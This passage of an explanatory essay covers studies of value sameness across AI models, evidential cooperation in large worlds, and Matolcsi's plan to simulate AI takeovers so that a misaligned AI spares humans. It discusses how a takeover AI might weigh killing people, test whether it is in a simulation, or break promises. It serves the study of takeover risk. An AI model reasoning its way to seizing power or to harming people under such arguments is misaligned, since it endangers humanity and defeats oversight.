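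*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) made that comparison across several languages. Answers from different people had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models and 0.857 for repeated answers from the same model. Switching models therefore adds some variety, but less than asking another person.

Similar writing doesn't prove similar values, so studies of moral and social judgements are more relevant. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions and compared the results with a survey of about 95,000 people worldwide. The models clustered at the edge of the human range. Most models' answers differed more from those of the closest-matching country than any two countries' answers differed from each other. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less across their own answers than people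 do within any country.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested ten models on 3,000 everyday dilemmas. The values behind their choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models. The average human pattern matched the models' almost perfectly, but individual people varied far more. *Who Owns That?* (2026) compared how people and 24 versions of AI models divided ownership in 42 scenarios, with a similar result. The models agreed with people about as much as people agreed with each other, but agreed with one another more.

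These studies differ on how closely models resemble the average person, but all three found less variety among the models than among people. Even if models match the human average, having less variety seriously weakens the protection against moral error, because the correct moral view may be one that only a few people hold.

AIs that took over might not be this similar. Companies train current models for similar customers, which may explain much of the sameness, and misaligned AIs might have gone wrong in different ways. An AI's answers to questions may also be weak evidence of what it would do. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the values that models reported correlated at only 0.32 with the values they acted on in the dilemmas. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41.

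If the sameness persisted, having many AIs would provide much less protection than it seems. In the earlier table, AIs with 1,000 random sets of values gave a satiable view an expected score of 0.0009. If 1,000 AIs had only five different sets of values between them, the score would be about 0.000005, not much better than with a single AI.

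## Cooperation with distant agents one cannot contact

A sole ruler, or a thousand AIs that think alike, would find few different minds to bargain with in the galaxies they controlled. But the universe probably extends far beyond what people or AIs from Earth could ever reach, and other civilisations may live there. Some researchers think it is possible to cooperate with them without communicating. The idea depends on a disputed claim about rational choice, which is easiest to see in a game between a person and a copy of that person.

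### Playing against a near-copy

Suppose a machine makes a near-copy of Anna and puts the two in separate rooms. Each can take $5 or give the other $20, and each cares only about her own money. Whatever the copy does, Anna ends up $5 richer by taking than by giving. But if both take, each gets $5, and if both give, each gets $20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always does better by being selfish, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate.

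According to causal decision theory, people should choose the act that would cause the best results. Anna can't affect her copy's choice, so on this view she should take the $5. According to evidential decision theory, people should choose the act that has the best expected results given that they choose it. The copy thinks as Anna does, so if Anna gives, the copy has probably given too. If the copy makes the same choice as Anna with probability p, her expected payoff in dollars is 20p from giving and 5 + 20(1 − p) from taking, so giving is better when p is above 62.5%.

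What happens in one room is evidence about what happens in the other, although neither affects the other. Similarly, someone who sees one calculator show 39 for 507 ÷ 13 knows what another calculator of the same model will show for the same problem.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, describes a version for 20 players, adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Each player can take $5 or give every other player $2, so each gets $5 if everyone takes and $38 if everyone gives. For an evidential decision theorist, giving has the higher expected payoff if it raises each other player's probability of giving by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With a billion other players, a rise of a few billionths would be enough, so weak correlations can matter a great deal if there are enough players.

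Hofstadter tried a similar game on 20 friends and colleagues, hoping they would reason their way to cooperation. Fourteen defected, and those who cooperated mostly had other reasons, such as not wanting a magazine to report that they had defected.

The argument also stops working once a player knows what the others have done. If a reliable witness tells Anna that her copy took the money, her own choice is no longer evidence of what the copy did. Some prisoner's dilemma experiments fit this pattern. People defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected and 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, but only 63% when they didn't know. Oesterheld notes that the usual explanation is irrationality, and doubts that most people reason evidentially in daily life.

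### From copies to other civilisations

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, based on each one's reasoning about what the other will do. In the version people usually discuss, each agent has a detailed model of the other, perhaps from knowing its program, and cooperates only if it predicts that the other will too. This can lead to an endless loop, because each agent has to predict what the other will predict about it, though programmers have found ways around this in some cases.

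In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), a person promotes values shared with distant agents because their own choice is evidence that similar reasoners make the same choice. This doesn't require a model of any particular partner. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats ECL as a special case of acausal trade and sees no sharp line between the two. Humans might be capable of ECL, but Treutlein thinks other kinds of acausal trade are probably feasible only for superhuman AI.

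Oesterheld's argument for ECL has four main premises:

1. **The universe contains a vast number of agents.** Space may be infinite, which the physicist Max Tegmark described in 2003 as the simplest and most popular cosmological model. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics would also provide enormous numbers of agents.
2. **Some of them make decisions in similar ways.** They don't have to be close copies. Suppose 99.99% of distant agents have no correlation with Anna at all, but a billion others are each 1% more likely to cooperate if she does. Her cooperation is then evidence that ten million more agents cooperate.
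3. **They have different values that others can serve.** They must care about what happens in places they will never see. Others must be able to work out roughly what they want and have the means to provide it, and everyone must gain from the exchange.
4. **Rational agents take correlations into account**, as evidential decision theorists do.

Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. They could reduce it slightly more, a gain of 1 by their own standards, or create a society full of art and science, a gain of 100 by other agents' standards. Far away, an art lover lives among plenty of art and many miserable creatures that would be easy to help. If the two reason alike, each has grounds to help the other's cause, because doing so is evidence that the other does the same.

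A simple calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose n agents have perfectly correlated choices. Each can produce b units of value for itself or c units for each of k agents chosen at random from the group. If all of them help others, each agent expects to be chosen n × k/n = k times, and so receives kc. Helping is better than self-service whenever

kc > b.

With k = 1, agents should promote a stranger's values whenever they can do more for those than for their own. Oesterheld concludes that all participants should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values.

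Ordinary trade requires each side to check that the other has delivered, but ECL does not. In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, a post about the paper, Oesterheld points out that the agents one helps need not be the ones who help in return. Anna may help a civilisation that can do nothing for her, because agents who could help her may face the same kind of choice.

### What Treutlein's model adds

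That calculation assumes that everyone faces the same choice and that their decisions match perfectly. Treutlein drops the first assumption by sorting agents into types, each with its own values and circumstances, and leaving every agent unsure which types live elsewhere. If the universe is large enough, almost all of the total an agent cares about depends on what others do rather than on what it does in its own region.

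With two types, the condition for gaining from a compromise is simple. Let q be the proportion of other agents that an agent expects to belong to the other type. Each of those agents adds G to the first agent's values by compromising. But agents of its own type compromise too, and each of them now adds L less. The agent gains if

q·G > (1 − q)·L.

If q is 25%, G has to be more than three times L. Doubting that the other type reasons similarly has the same effect as doubting that it exists, because both reduce the other type's weight.

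In Treutlein's examples, agents of each type can spend resources on either set of values, and they choose the Nash bargaining solution described earlier. The figures below follow from Treutlein's formulas. In the logarithmic case, each agent has a billion units of resources.

| Expected proportion of the other type (q) | Square-root returns: share spent on the other type | Square-root returns: gain | Logarithmic returns: share spent on the other type | Logarithmic returns: gain |
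|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |

With square-root returns, cooperation becomes almost worthless when agents think most others share their values. It keeps much more of its value with logarithmic returns, because the first few resources spent on a neglected value do a lot of good. Even then, two types can't quite double what they get, for the same reason that two galaxy owners can't more than double their value with a hybrid good.

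Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium to show when cooperation is rational. A dependency equilibrium is a set of beliefs about what everyone will do in which each agent's act is the best one, given what that act implies about the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players can cooperate in such an equilibrium. Treutlein proves that any compromise qualifies if it leaves every type of agent at least as well off as when all agents serve only themselves. But universal selfishness also qualifies, so the proof shows only that evidential reasoners can consistently cooperate. Whether they do depends on their initial beliefs about each other.

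Some agents can also end up worse off when others cooperate. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents who act separately get payoffs of 5, 5 and 15. The first two can get 8 each by pursuing a goal they share, but the third benefited from their separate projects and then gets at most 5. No deal can satisfy all three, because the first two would have a reason to leave any deal that gave the third agent 15. Agents in a large universe might therefore form rival groups instead of a single coalition.

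### How ECL would pay for consensus goods

In the earlier model of consensus goods, owners who valued their own projects a thousand times as much as the shared good needed a way to make everyone contribute. Forethought argues that ECL could do this instead of taxes. If someone spends a dollar on the consensus good, every correlated agent who values that good does so too, and the first person values all of that spending. If they spend the dollar on copies of themselves instead, correlated agents spend on copies of their own, which are worthless to the first person unless those agents are exact duplicates of them.

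Whether this pays depends on the ratio

(correlated agents who share the consensus values) / (correlated agents who share the idiosyncratic values).

If the person values their own projects k times as much as the consensus good, the consensus good is the better choice when this ratio is greater than k. More precisely, each agent should count in proportion to how strongly its choice correlates with the person's.

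That qualification can reverse the result. Suppose a ruler's choice correlates with those of a trillion agents who value the consensus good, a million of whom also value the ruler's pet project. If all the correlations are equally strong, the ratio is a million, so a ruler who values the project a thousand times as much as the consensus good should still fund the consensus good. But if the choice is certain evidence about the million and makes each of the others only 0.01% more likely to choose likewise, the ratio falls to about 100, and the ruler should fund the project. At 1%, the ratio would be about 10,000, and the ruler should fund the consensus good.

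Forethought's researchers disagree about how closely agents' values correlate with how they make decisions, and so about how large the ratio is. The ratio should be enormous for someone who cares only about their own consumption, because no distant agent cares about that person's consumption.

Someone who accepts this reasoning has no reason to free-ride. If an owner keeps a galaxy for private use and hopes that others will contribute, that choice is evidence that the others are doing the same. Agents whose choices don't correlate with the owner's may still benefit without contributing, but they would do so whatever the owner chose.

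A dictator also has a reason to take part. In the earlier model, a dictator contributed nothing to the consensus good because nobody else's contribution depended on the dictator's. With ECL, the dictator is one contributor among a vast number, so how widely people on Earth share power matters much less. This wouldn't help if the dictator had the fixed-share preferences described earlier.

Cooperation with aliens and distant AIs could also correct humans' bias towards funding minds like their own. Forethought thinks producing a good that appeals to many kinds of minds is more likely to be the morally best use of resources.

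For people who are already altruists, ECL's effect on the reachable galaxies is less clear. A total utilitarian who filled a galaxy with art for distant art lovers would expect them to create happy lives in return, but in places nobody from Earth can visit. Total value could rise by the utilitarian's standards while the value of humanity's own future fell. ECL most clearly improves that future when it moves resources from pet projects to something good.

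### Reasons for doubt

Causal decision theorists reject the fourth premise. They argue that our choices have no effect on what distant agents do, so by helping them we give something up and get nothing in return. In a 2014 survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the best-known test case, and about 20% gave the evidential one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour the causal answer. Experience can't settle the disagreement. If Anna and her copy both give and end up with $20, a causal decision theorist will say that the copy would have given anyway and that Anna could have had $25.

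Critics also argue that evidential reasoning gives bad advice in other cases. Suppose a gene makes people likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, while gum itself protects against abscesses. Chewing is evidence of having the gene, so an evidential decision theorist seems to have to avoid gum, which is absurd. Oesterheld replies that this correlation comes from a shared cause, and that some decision theories count only correlations that come from similar reasoning. Even a strict evidential decision theorist might chew, because a decision based on medical data instead of a craving may not be evidence about the gene.

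Treutlein mentions a wager that might persuade people who are unsure about evidential decision theory to cooperate. If the theory is right, a choice is linked to outcomes across a vast universe, so even a small probability that it is right could justify cooperating. But the same reasoning would let almost any theory with high enough stakes outweigh more plausible ones, which is a reason to be wary of the wager.

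Even committed evidential decision theorists may find the correlations too weak or too narrow to justify cooperating. Anna's choice might be good evidence only about agents so similar to her that they share her values, and she gains little by cooperating with them. Oesterheld thinks this is unlikely because agents with very different goals can use the same method of choosing. *Implications of ECL* guesses that a person's choice is at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people with the same values. That guess concerns humans who already know the argument for ECL, and the figure for aliens or AIs could be far lower. Even among Hofstadter's 20 players, who shared a culture and faced the same puzzle, 14 defected and 6 cooperated.

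A deeper problem with estimating these correlations is that each agent is trying to work out what its choice implies about others who are trying to work out the same thing. Treutlein says nobody has solved this, and quotes Max Daniel's comment on a draft. Daniel gives the problem as one reason to doubt that ECL has practical implications for humans.

Cooperators also need to know what distant agents want. A small mistake could matter a great deal, as with the AI that shared every human value except the desire for novelty. Oesterheld thinks rough guesses could still help, since they don't have to fit any particular species. If agents' values lie close together, a guess that is wrong for one group will probably suit another. If the values form small clusters with wide gaps, the guess may suit nobody. Studies of how evolution and culture shape values could provide some clues, but *Implications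 of ECL* recommends leaving most of these questions to future decision-makers, who will probably know much more. Some of this research took place at the Center on Long-Term Risk, but CLR's *Overview* says ECL is not currently one of the center's research priorities.

The values that distant agents share may also be poor. Forethought worries that civilisations capable of ECL may tend to value whatever helped them get that far, such as survival, growth and knowledge. If they agreed to fill galaxies with self-maintaining machinery that feels nothing, ECL would direct nearly all resources to a use that creates almost no value. The loss would be small if those resources would otherwise have gone to monuments, but large if altruists had planned to use them.

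### Whether an AI that took over would take part

A misaligned AI could accept the argument for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) as readily as a human could, since an agent doesn't need good values to reason about correlations. An AI that wanted paperclips everywhere could gain from cooperating with distant civilisations that could make them. An AI that cared only about its own reward signal would gain nothing, because distant agents couldn't affect that signal. It is also unclear which decision theory an AI would have after training.

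*Implications of ECL* suggests that an AI which took part in this kind of cooperation might give humanity "a solar-system-sized utopia instead of killing us". This would require some distant agents to value the survival of civilisations like ours more than anything else the AI could do for them with the same resources. Aliens who had kept control of their own AI might well feel this way. The AI would also be unusually well placed to satisfy them, since it, unlike them, would have living humans whose lives it could spare.

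Even so, a single solar system would count for almost nothing to a total utilitarian, though it would matter enormously to the people alive at the time. The same is true of the slight kindness that Christiano hopes for.

No published estimate gives human values a larger share, but Treutlein's examples show what it would depend on. If an AI expected 10% of correlated agents to have human-like values, and those agents were equally confident that most others were like them, it would spend about 1% of its resources on human values with square-root returns and 10% with logarithmic returns. If both sides had linear preferences for different things and could produce them equally well, neither would gain from an exchange, and human values would get nothing. An AI with linear preferences might still contribute to a consensus good, provided it valued that good at least slightly. (The next section considers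 a different way to influence such an AI, through simulations.)

Whether humans keep control would still matter under ECL. Oesterheld argues that even if every AI joins the same compromise, the values each one started with matter, because the compromise depends on what the participants want. If m equally powerful civilisations each build an AI that takes part, each civilisation can determine about 1/m of the values that guide all m AIs, which adds up to as much influence as full control over one AI. A civilisation that loses control of its AI loses that influence, and if most civilisations like ours lose control, human-like values will have little weight anywhere.

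## Simulations as a way to bargain with an AI that has taken over

An AI that has taken over might spare the humans in its power if it thought someone could be secretly testing it. Suppose humans keep control of AI in some worlds and lose it in others. These worlds could be distant planets much like Earth, or branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Where humans keep control, they could later simulate AI takeovers and reward the simulated AIs that spare the simulated humans. An AI that had really taken over would then have to consider that it might be in a simulation.

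This is a form of acausal trade, but the AI only has to estimate how likely it is to be in a simulation and what the simulators would reward. It doesn't have to work out how its choices correlate with those of distant agents.

### From deterrence to payment

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who posted it in 2007 on SL4, a message board about advanced AI. Nelson imagined a rogue AI that wants to calculate some number to 400 decimal places and is about to turn the Earth into a computer to do it. He suggested that people promise in advance that, if a friendly AI came along instead, they would ask it to recreate the rogue AI with the beliefs and observations the original would have had. They would let the copy finish its calculation if it became friendly, but switch it off before it finished if it tried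 to destroy humanity. The real rogue AI would have read the promise on the internet, and could not tell whether it was the original or the copy.

*Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), a post on a blog about this plan, lists many ways the plan could fail. An earlier post compares the plan with a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which someone threatens to torture a copy of a villain called Dr. Evil. Dr. Evil can't tell whether he is the copy, so Elga concludes that he should give in, though Elga was not entirely comfortable with this. Another post suggests that people commit more openly, to whichever promise a future AI judges most useful, as long as keeping it takes no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources.

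Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in his book *Superintelligence*, calling it "anthropic capture". *Message to Any Future AI* addresses AIs and argues that they are probably being tested for benevolence inside a simulation with an unknown number of levels. An AI that recognized one level as a simulation still couldn't be sure that the next level was real.

Matolcsi proposes offering the AI a reward, whereas Nelson relied on the threat of switching it off. Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to be better off for having existed, even those that refuse the deal, partly for moral reasons and partly because a sensible AI might ignore threats.

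### The offer, step by step

His proposal works like this:

1. Humans who have kept control settle much of the universe and spend a small fraction of it on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations have to fool an AI that is only just clever enough to take over its world. If computers can't manage this, humans could use real planets and surround them with fake stars.
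2. When an AI takes over one of these worlds, the humans outside watch what it does.
3. To pass, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave people unharmed, and change its own code so that it will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
4. If it passes, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten real planets to use as it likes, as long as it tortures nobody. If it harms people or starts testing whether its world is real, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a computer to live on.
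5. An AI in the real world can't tell whether anyone is watching, so it does the same. Once it has bound itself, it can conquer the rest of the universe. It will grow more confident that its world is real, but by then it can no longer choose to harm the people on Earth.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that humans can't punish a superintelligence for breaking its word, so it has no practical reason to keep a promise. This is why timing matters in Matolcsi's deal, which asks the AI to bind itself while it is still unsure who has power over it. To do this, the AI must control its future goals and those of its successors, which is the problem its makers failed to solve. Matolcsi thinks the AI would want to solve this problem anyway before building anything smarter than itself.

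Soares, who had argued that decision theory would not save humanity, also doubted that people could describe a good future precisely enough to bargain for it. Matolcsi avoids most of this difficulty by asking for very little. The AI has to predict what the simulators would reward, much as it learned in training to predict what people would approve of. "Leave people alone" is fairly easy to predict. He would subtract planets from the AI's reward in proportion to the number of people it killed, but would still give it two planets if it let some humans live in freedom.

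### When an AI should accept

Let q be the AI's credence that it is in such a simulation. If it is, complying earns it a share r of the real universe's resources for its own aims, and refusing earns it nothing. If its world is real, complying means giving up a share c of the resources it has captured. An AI with linear preferences should comply if

q·r > (1 − q)·c.

Suppose the AI has to give up a trillionth of its resources (c = 10<sup>−12</sup>) and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is in a simulation. Then r has to be more than 99 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, or about 10<sup>−10</sup>. The AI's reward for giving up about ten billion stars would therefore have to be roughly two of the 20 billion reachable galaxies.

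The table shows the smallest reward that would persuade a linear AI to make different sacrifices:

| What the AI gives up | Share (c) | Reward needed if q = 1% | Reward needed if q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 10<sup>−22</sup> | about 10<sup>−20</sup> | 10<sup>−22</sup> |
| Ten billion stars | 10<sup>−12</sup> | about 10<sup>−10</sup> | 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| A hundredth of the universe | 0.01 | 99% | 1% |
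| Half the universe | 0.5 | more than everything | 50% |

At a credence of 1%, humans could get at most about 1% of the universe in trade, and only by handing over all of their own. At either credence, they could get a small reserve by giving up little.

An AI that spares Earth may lose more than one planet, because turning Earth into factories could be the quickest way to start settling space. Matolcsi cites a calculation by Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of those reachable now. Allowing for aliens who might take territory in the meantime, Matolcsi estimates the loss from a year's delay at one part in 100 million at most. He thinks people would easily contribute one part in ten million of their resources to make up for that loss.

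Whether that is enough depends on how often humans keep control. Suppose they do so in a fraction p of worlds, run N simulations in each, and spend a share R of their resources on rewards, so that each simulated AI gets R/N. An AI that gives every simulation the same weight as a real takeover will think

q = pN/(pN + 1 − p).

Putting this into the condition gives

p·R > (1 − p)·c.

The number of simulations, N, cancels out because running a thousand times as many raises the AI's credence that it is in one but cuts the reward for each AI to a thousandth. If humans keep control in a tenth of worlds (p), they have to offer more than nine times as much (R) as they ask for (c). With R at 10<sup>−7</sup> and c at 10<sup>−8</sup>, the deal works only if p is above about 9%. If the delay is closer to a month, as a commenter quoted earlier estimated, p only has to be above about 0.8%.

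Soares made the same point without using algebra. He thought the simulations and their number were unnecessary, and that the proposal was really for surviving branches of humanity to compensate AIs in other branches. Matolcsi largely agreed for AIs that maximise expected value and reason well about acausal trade. He kept the simulations in the proposal because the first AI to take over might not reason that way.

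### What the deal is worth on different moral views

Suppose p is 10%, and humans who keep control give up ten galaxies, a trivial share of 20 billion, so that AIs elsewhere will leave one galaxy to humans. If every AI accepts, the expected score rises from about 0.1 to 0.955 on a satiable view where a future with one well-run galaxy scores 0.95.

If value is linear in resources, the same deal loses value. Humans give up ten galaxies in a tenth of worlds, an expected loss of one galaxy, and gain one galaxy in the other nine tenths, an expected gain of 0.9. Two sides that both value the same resources linearly can't both gain from such an exchange, whatever the numbers. Matolcsi says a total utilitarian should consider the deal bad. He supports it because he also doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

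Linear altruists could do much better if the AI had diminishing returns. Suppose it values its share of the universe at the square root of that share, and gives every simulation equal weight. Humans again keep control in a tenth of worlds, but they now run 1,000 simulations in each, so the AI is about 99% confident that it is in one. It would give up half the universe for a reward of about seven millionths of the universe. Rewarding all 1,000 simulated AIs would take only 0.7% of humans' resources, and in return humans would get half the universe wherever they had lost control. The number of simulations matters because many small rewards are worth more to such AIs than one large reward of the same total size.

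Matolcsi describes an even more favourable case, an AI that only wants to survive or to finish some limited task. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to an AI aligned with humans. If it merely spared humans, the simulators would let it live with 50% probability, and if it harmed humans needlessly, with at most 25% probability. An AI that was 50% confident it was in a simulation, and sure it would survive in the real world, would have a 75% chance of survival if it only spared humans and a nearly 100% chance if it handed over power.

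But anyone else could make the same offer. Commenters on Matolcsi's post pointed out that an AI willing to give up the universe for so little would attract many offers, and competition would raise the amount it could demand in return. Soares added that an AI might treat a large number of simulated copies as a threat and ignore it. Matolcsi came to think that getting more than Earth this way was less likely than he had first believed.

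### Whether enough humans survive to pay

Soares had criticised versions of the idea in which humans reward an AI using only the resources it gives them. An AI that hands over a tenth of the universe can't get back more than a tenth, so it has no reason to agree. Matolcsi's version avoids this problem because the reward comes from worlds where humans won. Soares therefore asked how many such worlds there are.

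Soares argued that someone can give humanity a 20% chance of success without thinking that it succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from the present. Aligning AI might be either manageable in nearly every branch or hopeless in nearly every one, and people don't yet know which. If it is hopeless, survival might require about 75 lucky quantum coin tosses in a row. The surviving branches would then have a weight of about 2<sup>−75</sup>, and even if the survivors gave up everything they owned, they could get only about a quarter of one star for the other branches.

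Matolcsi replied that the help doesn't have to come from branches that split off recently. Civilisations that separated from ours 200 years ago could also face the problem, be unsure of success and decide to help those that failed. Another commenter gave Soares's own career as a counterexample. Quantum events 35 years ago could have decided whether someone like him was born, and if his work lowers the risk by even one part in ten billion, those events can change humanity's prospects by far more than 2<sup>−75</sup>.

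Soares accepted that 75 coin tosses could change a great deal over several decades, but thought people in branches that separated long ago would then have an enormous number of doomed populations to save. They also couldn't tell which populations had really existed, so he expected them to waste most of the resources they offered on saving imaginary ones.

He withdrew this last argument after discussing a bet with Matolcsi. A simulated civilisation doesn't have to match a particular real one. As long as the simulated AIs have the same range of values as real ones, and no AI can tell whether it is simulated, each can expect to get more of what it wants if they all accept the deal. Simulators could even wait until real aliens in their own region were about to lose control of an AI, and use those aliens as the test.

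Soares still thought the hidden test was unnecessary, because if an AI keeps copies of the people it conquers, aliens who meet it can buy those copies. But he thought such buyers would often act more on their own tastes than from an obligation to return a favour, so the future they gave people might well be strange and unpleasant.

### Who deserves the credit

Matolcsi argued that if people today decide to give up some resources whenever they win, that decision helps save them when they lose, because people like them elsewhere make the same choice. Soares compared this to a child who sees a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says they would do the same if they were big and strong. The child may think slightly like the fireman but deserves almost none of the credit. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for distant civilisations but not for branches that contain genetic copies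 of people alive today, because the copies' decisions are much more closely linked to those of the people alive today.

How much credit humanity deserves for its own rescue affects what people should do now. Promises made on Earth hardly matter if strangers will rescue humanity out of kindness, but if the rescue depends on similar people making similar decisions, people's willingness to give something in return helps make it possible.

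Another commenter proposed treating the arrangement as insurance. Civilisations that don't yet know how competent they are would agree to put perhaps a thousandth of their resources into saving those that fail. If a tenth of them succeed, this provides about a ten-thousandth of a universe for each failure, which would cover thousands of years of delay at Matolcsi's upper estimate. If only one in a million succeeds, it provides about a billionth, enough for about a month of delay.

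Soares doubted that careful civilisations would join, because he thought humanity looked like a lifelong smoker with a tumour in his throat, to whom nobody would sell health insurance at the normal price. The commenter replied that the smoker could have joined at the age of ten, before he ever smoked. A civilisation that decides as if it did not yet know how it would turn out has the same reason to join.

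Insurance also works badly when every member fails for the same reason. A 2025 post that links to Matolcsi's discusses whether civilisations should randomise if one survivor can rescue the others. Suppose every civilisation has to choose between two plans for developing AI, one that always works and one that always fails, without knowing which is which. If they all choose the same plan, there is an even chance that nobody survives to rescue the others. If each tosses a coin, about half survive. For someone with a satiable view, being certain of a few survivors could be worth much more than a gamble on everyone surviving or dying together.

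### Whether they would keep the promise

Wei Dai argued that people today can't bind their future selves, just as an adult would ignore a childhood promise to spend any fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep such a promise if it took only one part in 100 million of the fortune. Dai replied that such a small fraction seems negligible today because people run short of good ways to spend money, but that it would be a real loss to a utilitarian who always had a use for more galaxies.

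Matolcsi shared some of this worry. He feared that after a million safe years he would feel no urgency and decide he had been a total utilitarian all along. Another commenter thought that, for now, people should promise only to consider the plan carefully once they were safe, because acausal trade could expose them to blackmail. Matolcsi agreed that nobody should commit firmly until people understood that risk better.

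The plan doesn't need many supporters, however. If 8 billion people divided the reachable universe equally, 80 of them would own one part in 100 million, which is Matolcsi's upper estimate of the share lost to a year's delay. If humans keep control in a tenth of worlds, they would have to give nine times that share, so about 720 people would have to give everything they owned, or 72,000 would have to give 1%. At least a few tens of thousands would probably contribute if they remembered being afraid for their families. But if everyone came to share one linear view, or a single ruler owned everything, there might be no one willing to contribute.

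### AIs that refuse or see through it

An AI may never take the argument seriously. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* notes that simulation arguments almost never change what people do, and that the same might be true of other powerful minds. An AI could also treat the offer as coercion and ignore it on principle. One commenter on Matolcsi's post objected that an AI that accepted such reasoning could be fooled by anyone who described a large enough imaginary reward, and so would never manage to take over. This objection is weaker if humans really do give the promised reward, because the AI then gets more of what it wants on average.

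Some AIs might detect the simulation. Soares thought simulations built with today's technology wouldn't fool anyone. Matolcsi agreed, but he expects the simulations to be built by a civilisation that has settled galaxies. Such a civilisation could show the AI false data or even interfere with its thinking, so the simulators might be the source of any confidence the AI had that its world was real. Matolcsi wasn't sure that interfering with an AI's mind would be ethical.

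Accurate prediction could replace convincing simulations, as in other kinds of acausal trade. But an AI that has only just taken over may be bad at predicting whether humans in another world would give it something in return for sparing people, and sparing them would require it to give up the most in those first days.

A more serious weakness is that an AI may gain more from taking over quickly than from sparing people. If using weapons of mass destruction raised its chance of taking over by one percentage point, that would be worth 1% of the universe, or 200 million galaxies. Even an AI that was 99% sure it was in a simulation would value the advantage at about two million galaxies, while Matolcsi's reward is ten planets. He accepts that the deal would do little to prevent killing during a takeover, but still considers the deal a strong argument against anyone who is more than 80% sure that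 an AI would kill literally everyone. The argument is strong if AIs that take over usually calculate as the formula assumes, but nobody has yet been able to observe whether they do.

If an AI cares only about reward, anyone who might control that reward could influence it. A February 2026 post that links to Matolcsi's discusses whether such AIs would respond to distant incentives. If they would, humans could gain a way to influence an AI after a takeover, but strangers in other worlds could also influence the AIs that developers are still trying to train.

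### Other simulators and the cosmic host

One commenter pointed out that an AI that had wiped out humanity could also simulate its own past and reward copies that ignored the humans' offer. If AIs win much more often than humans do, they can run far more simulations. Matolcsi replied that humans would offer more, because some humans would give up many planets to save Earth, while an AI that values resources linearly would not give up many planets to gain one. The rival offer also adds nothing for an AI that wants paperclips, since its victorious successor would make those paperclips anyway.

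If many kinds of simulators want different things, an AI may not know which to please. Soares asked why they would reward an AI for sparing humans in particular and not for building giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi thinks successful humans are the most obvious candidates, since they have a clear reason to simulate Earth just before an AI takes over. Another commenter asked whether humans should then be kinder to crows, in case the descendants of crows run the simulation. Matolcsi thought the cases differed because no crow ever feared a human takeover or hoped to reward humans who spared crows.

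Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for the agents whose preferences or agreements have the most influence on the largest scale. They could include simulators, civilisations in other galaxies, superintelligent AIs or gods. He argues that people may have moral and practical reasons to build AI that respects the host's norms as well as human wishes.

His proposal is mainly about what humans should build, but it also matters for a takeover. If the host's norms protect weaker species, a misaligned AI might spare humans even if other humans offered it nothing. If the host cares about something else, its wishes could outweigh Matolcsi's offer. The AI would know very little about those wishes, but it could read a specific human promise on the internet. That gives the human offer an advantage, though perhaps a small one if the host controls far more resources.

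### The people inside the simulations

A realistic simulation of a takeover may contain real suffering. If 1,000 simulations each held 8 billion conscious people, 8 trillion people would live through an AI takeover, or something close to one. For an AI with linear preferences, the number of simulations doesn't change how much humanity would have to offer it, so there is little reason to run that many. More simulations help mainly with AIs that have diminishing returns or that simply count how many copies of themselves exist.

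Matolcsi would prefer to fill the simulations with volunteers playing parts, or with figures that behave like people but feel nothing. If neither would fool the AI, he would give everyone in the simulations an afterlife good enough that they were eventually glad to have lived. He admits that not everyone believes later happiness can make up for earlier suffering. Those who don't might reject the whole plan, since it could harm far more people than it saved.

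One commenter suggested that instead of bargaining, future humans could simulate people who were about to die in other worlds, then take them out of the simulation and let them live. This needs no cooperation from an AI, and someone who thinks a perfect copy of a person is that person may see little reason to bargain for anything more. The proposal would not satisfy someone who wants the original people to go on living on the original Earth.

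The simulators also have duties to the AI, which may be conscious. They can't use an actor in its place, and if they never simulated conscious AIs, a conscious AI in the real world would know that nobody was testing it. The AI's aims could also be cruel. Matolcsi's example is an AI whose great joy is hunting foxes. He would offer it 30 planets instead of ten if it agreed to hunt robot foxes that felt nothing, though he accepts that some AIs might want things that have no acceptable substitute.

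Matolcsi's rule that every simulated AI must end up glad to exist leaves one gap. An AI that could only ever be miserable would know that no simulator following the rule had created it. It could then conclude that its world was real and that it had nothing to gain by sparing anyone. Matolcsi thinks such an AI is unlikely, and he would keep the rule anyway.
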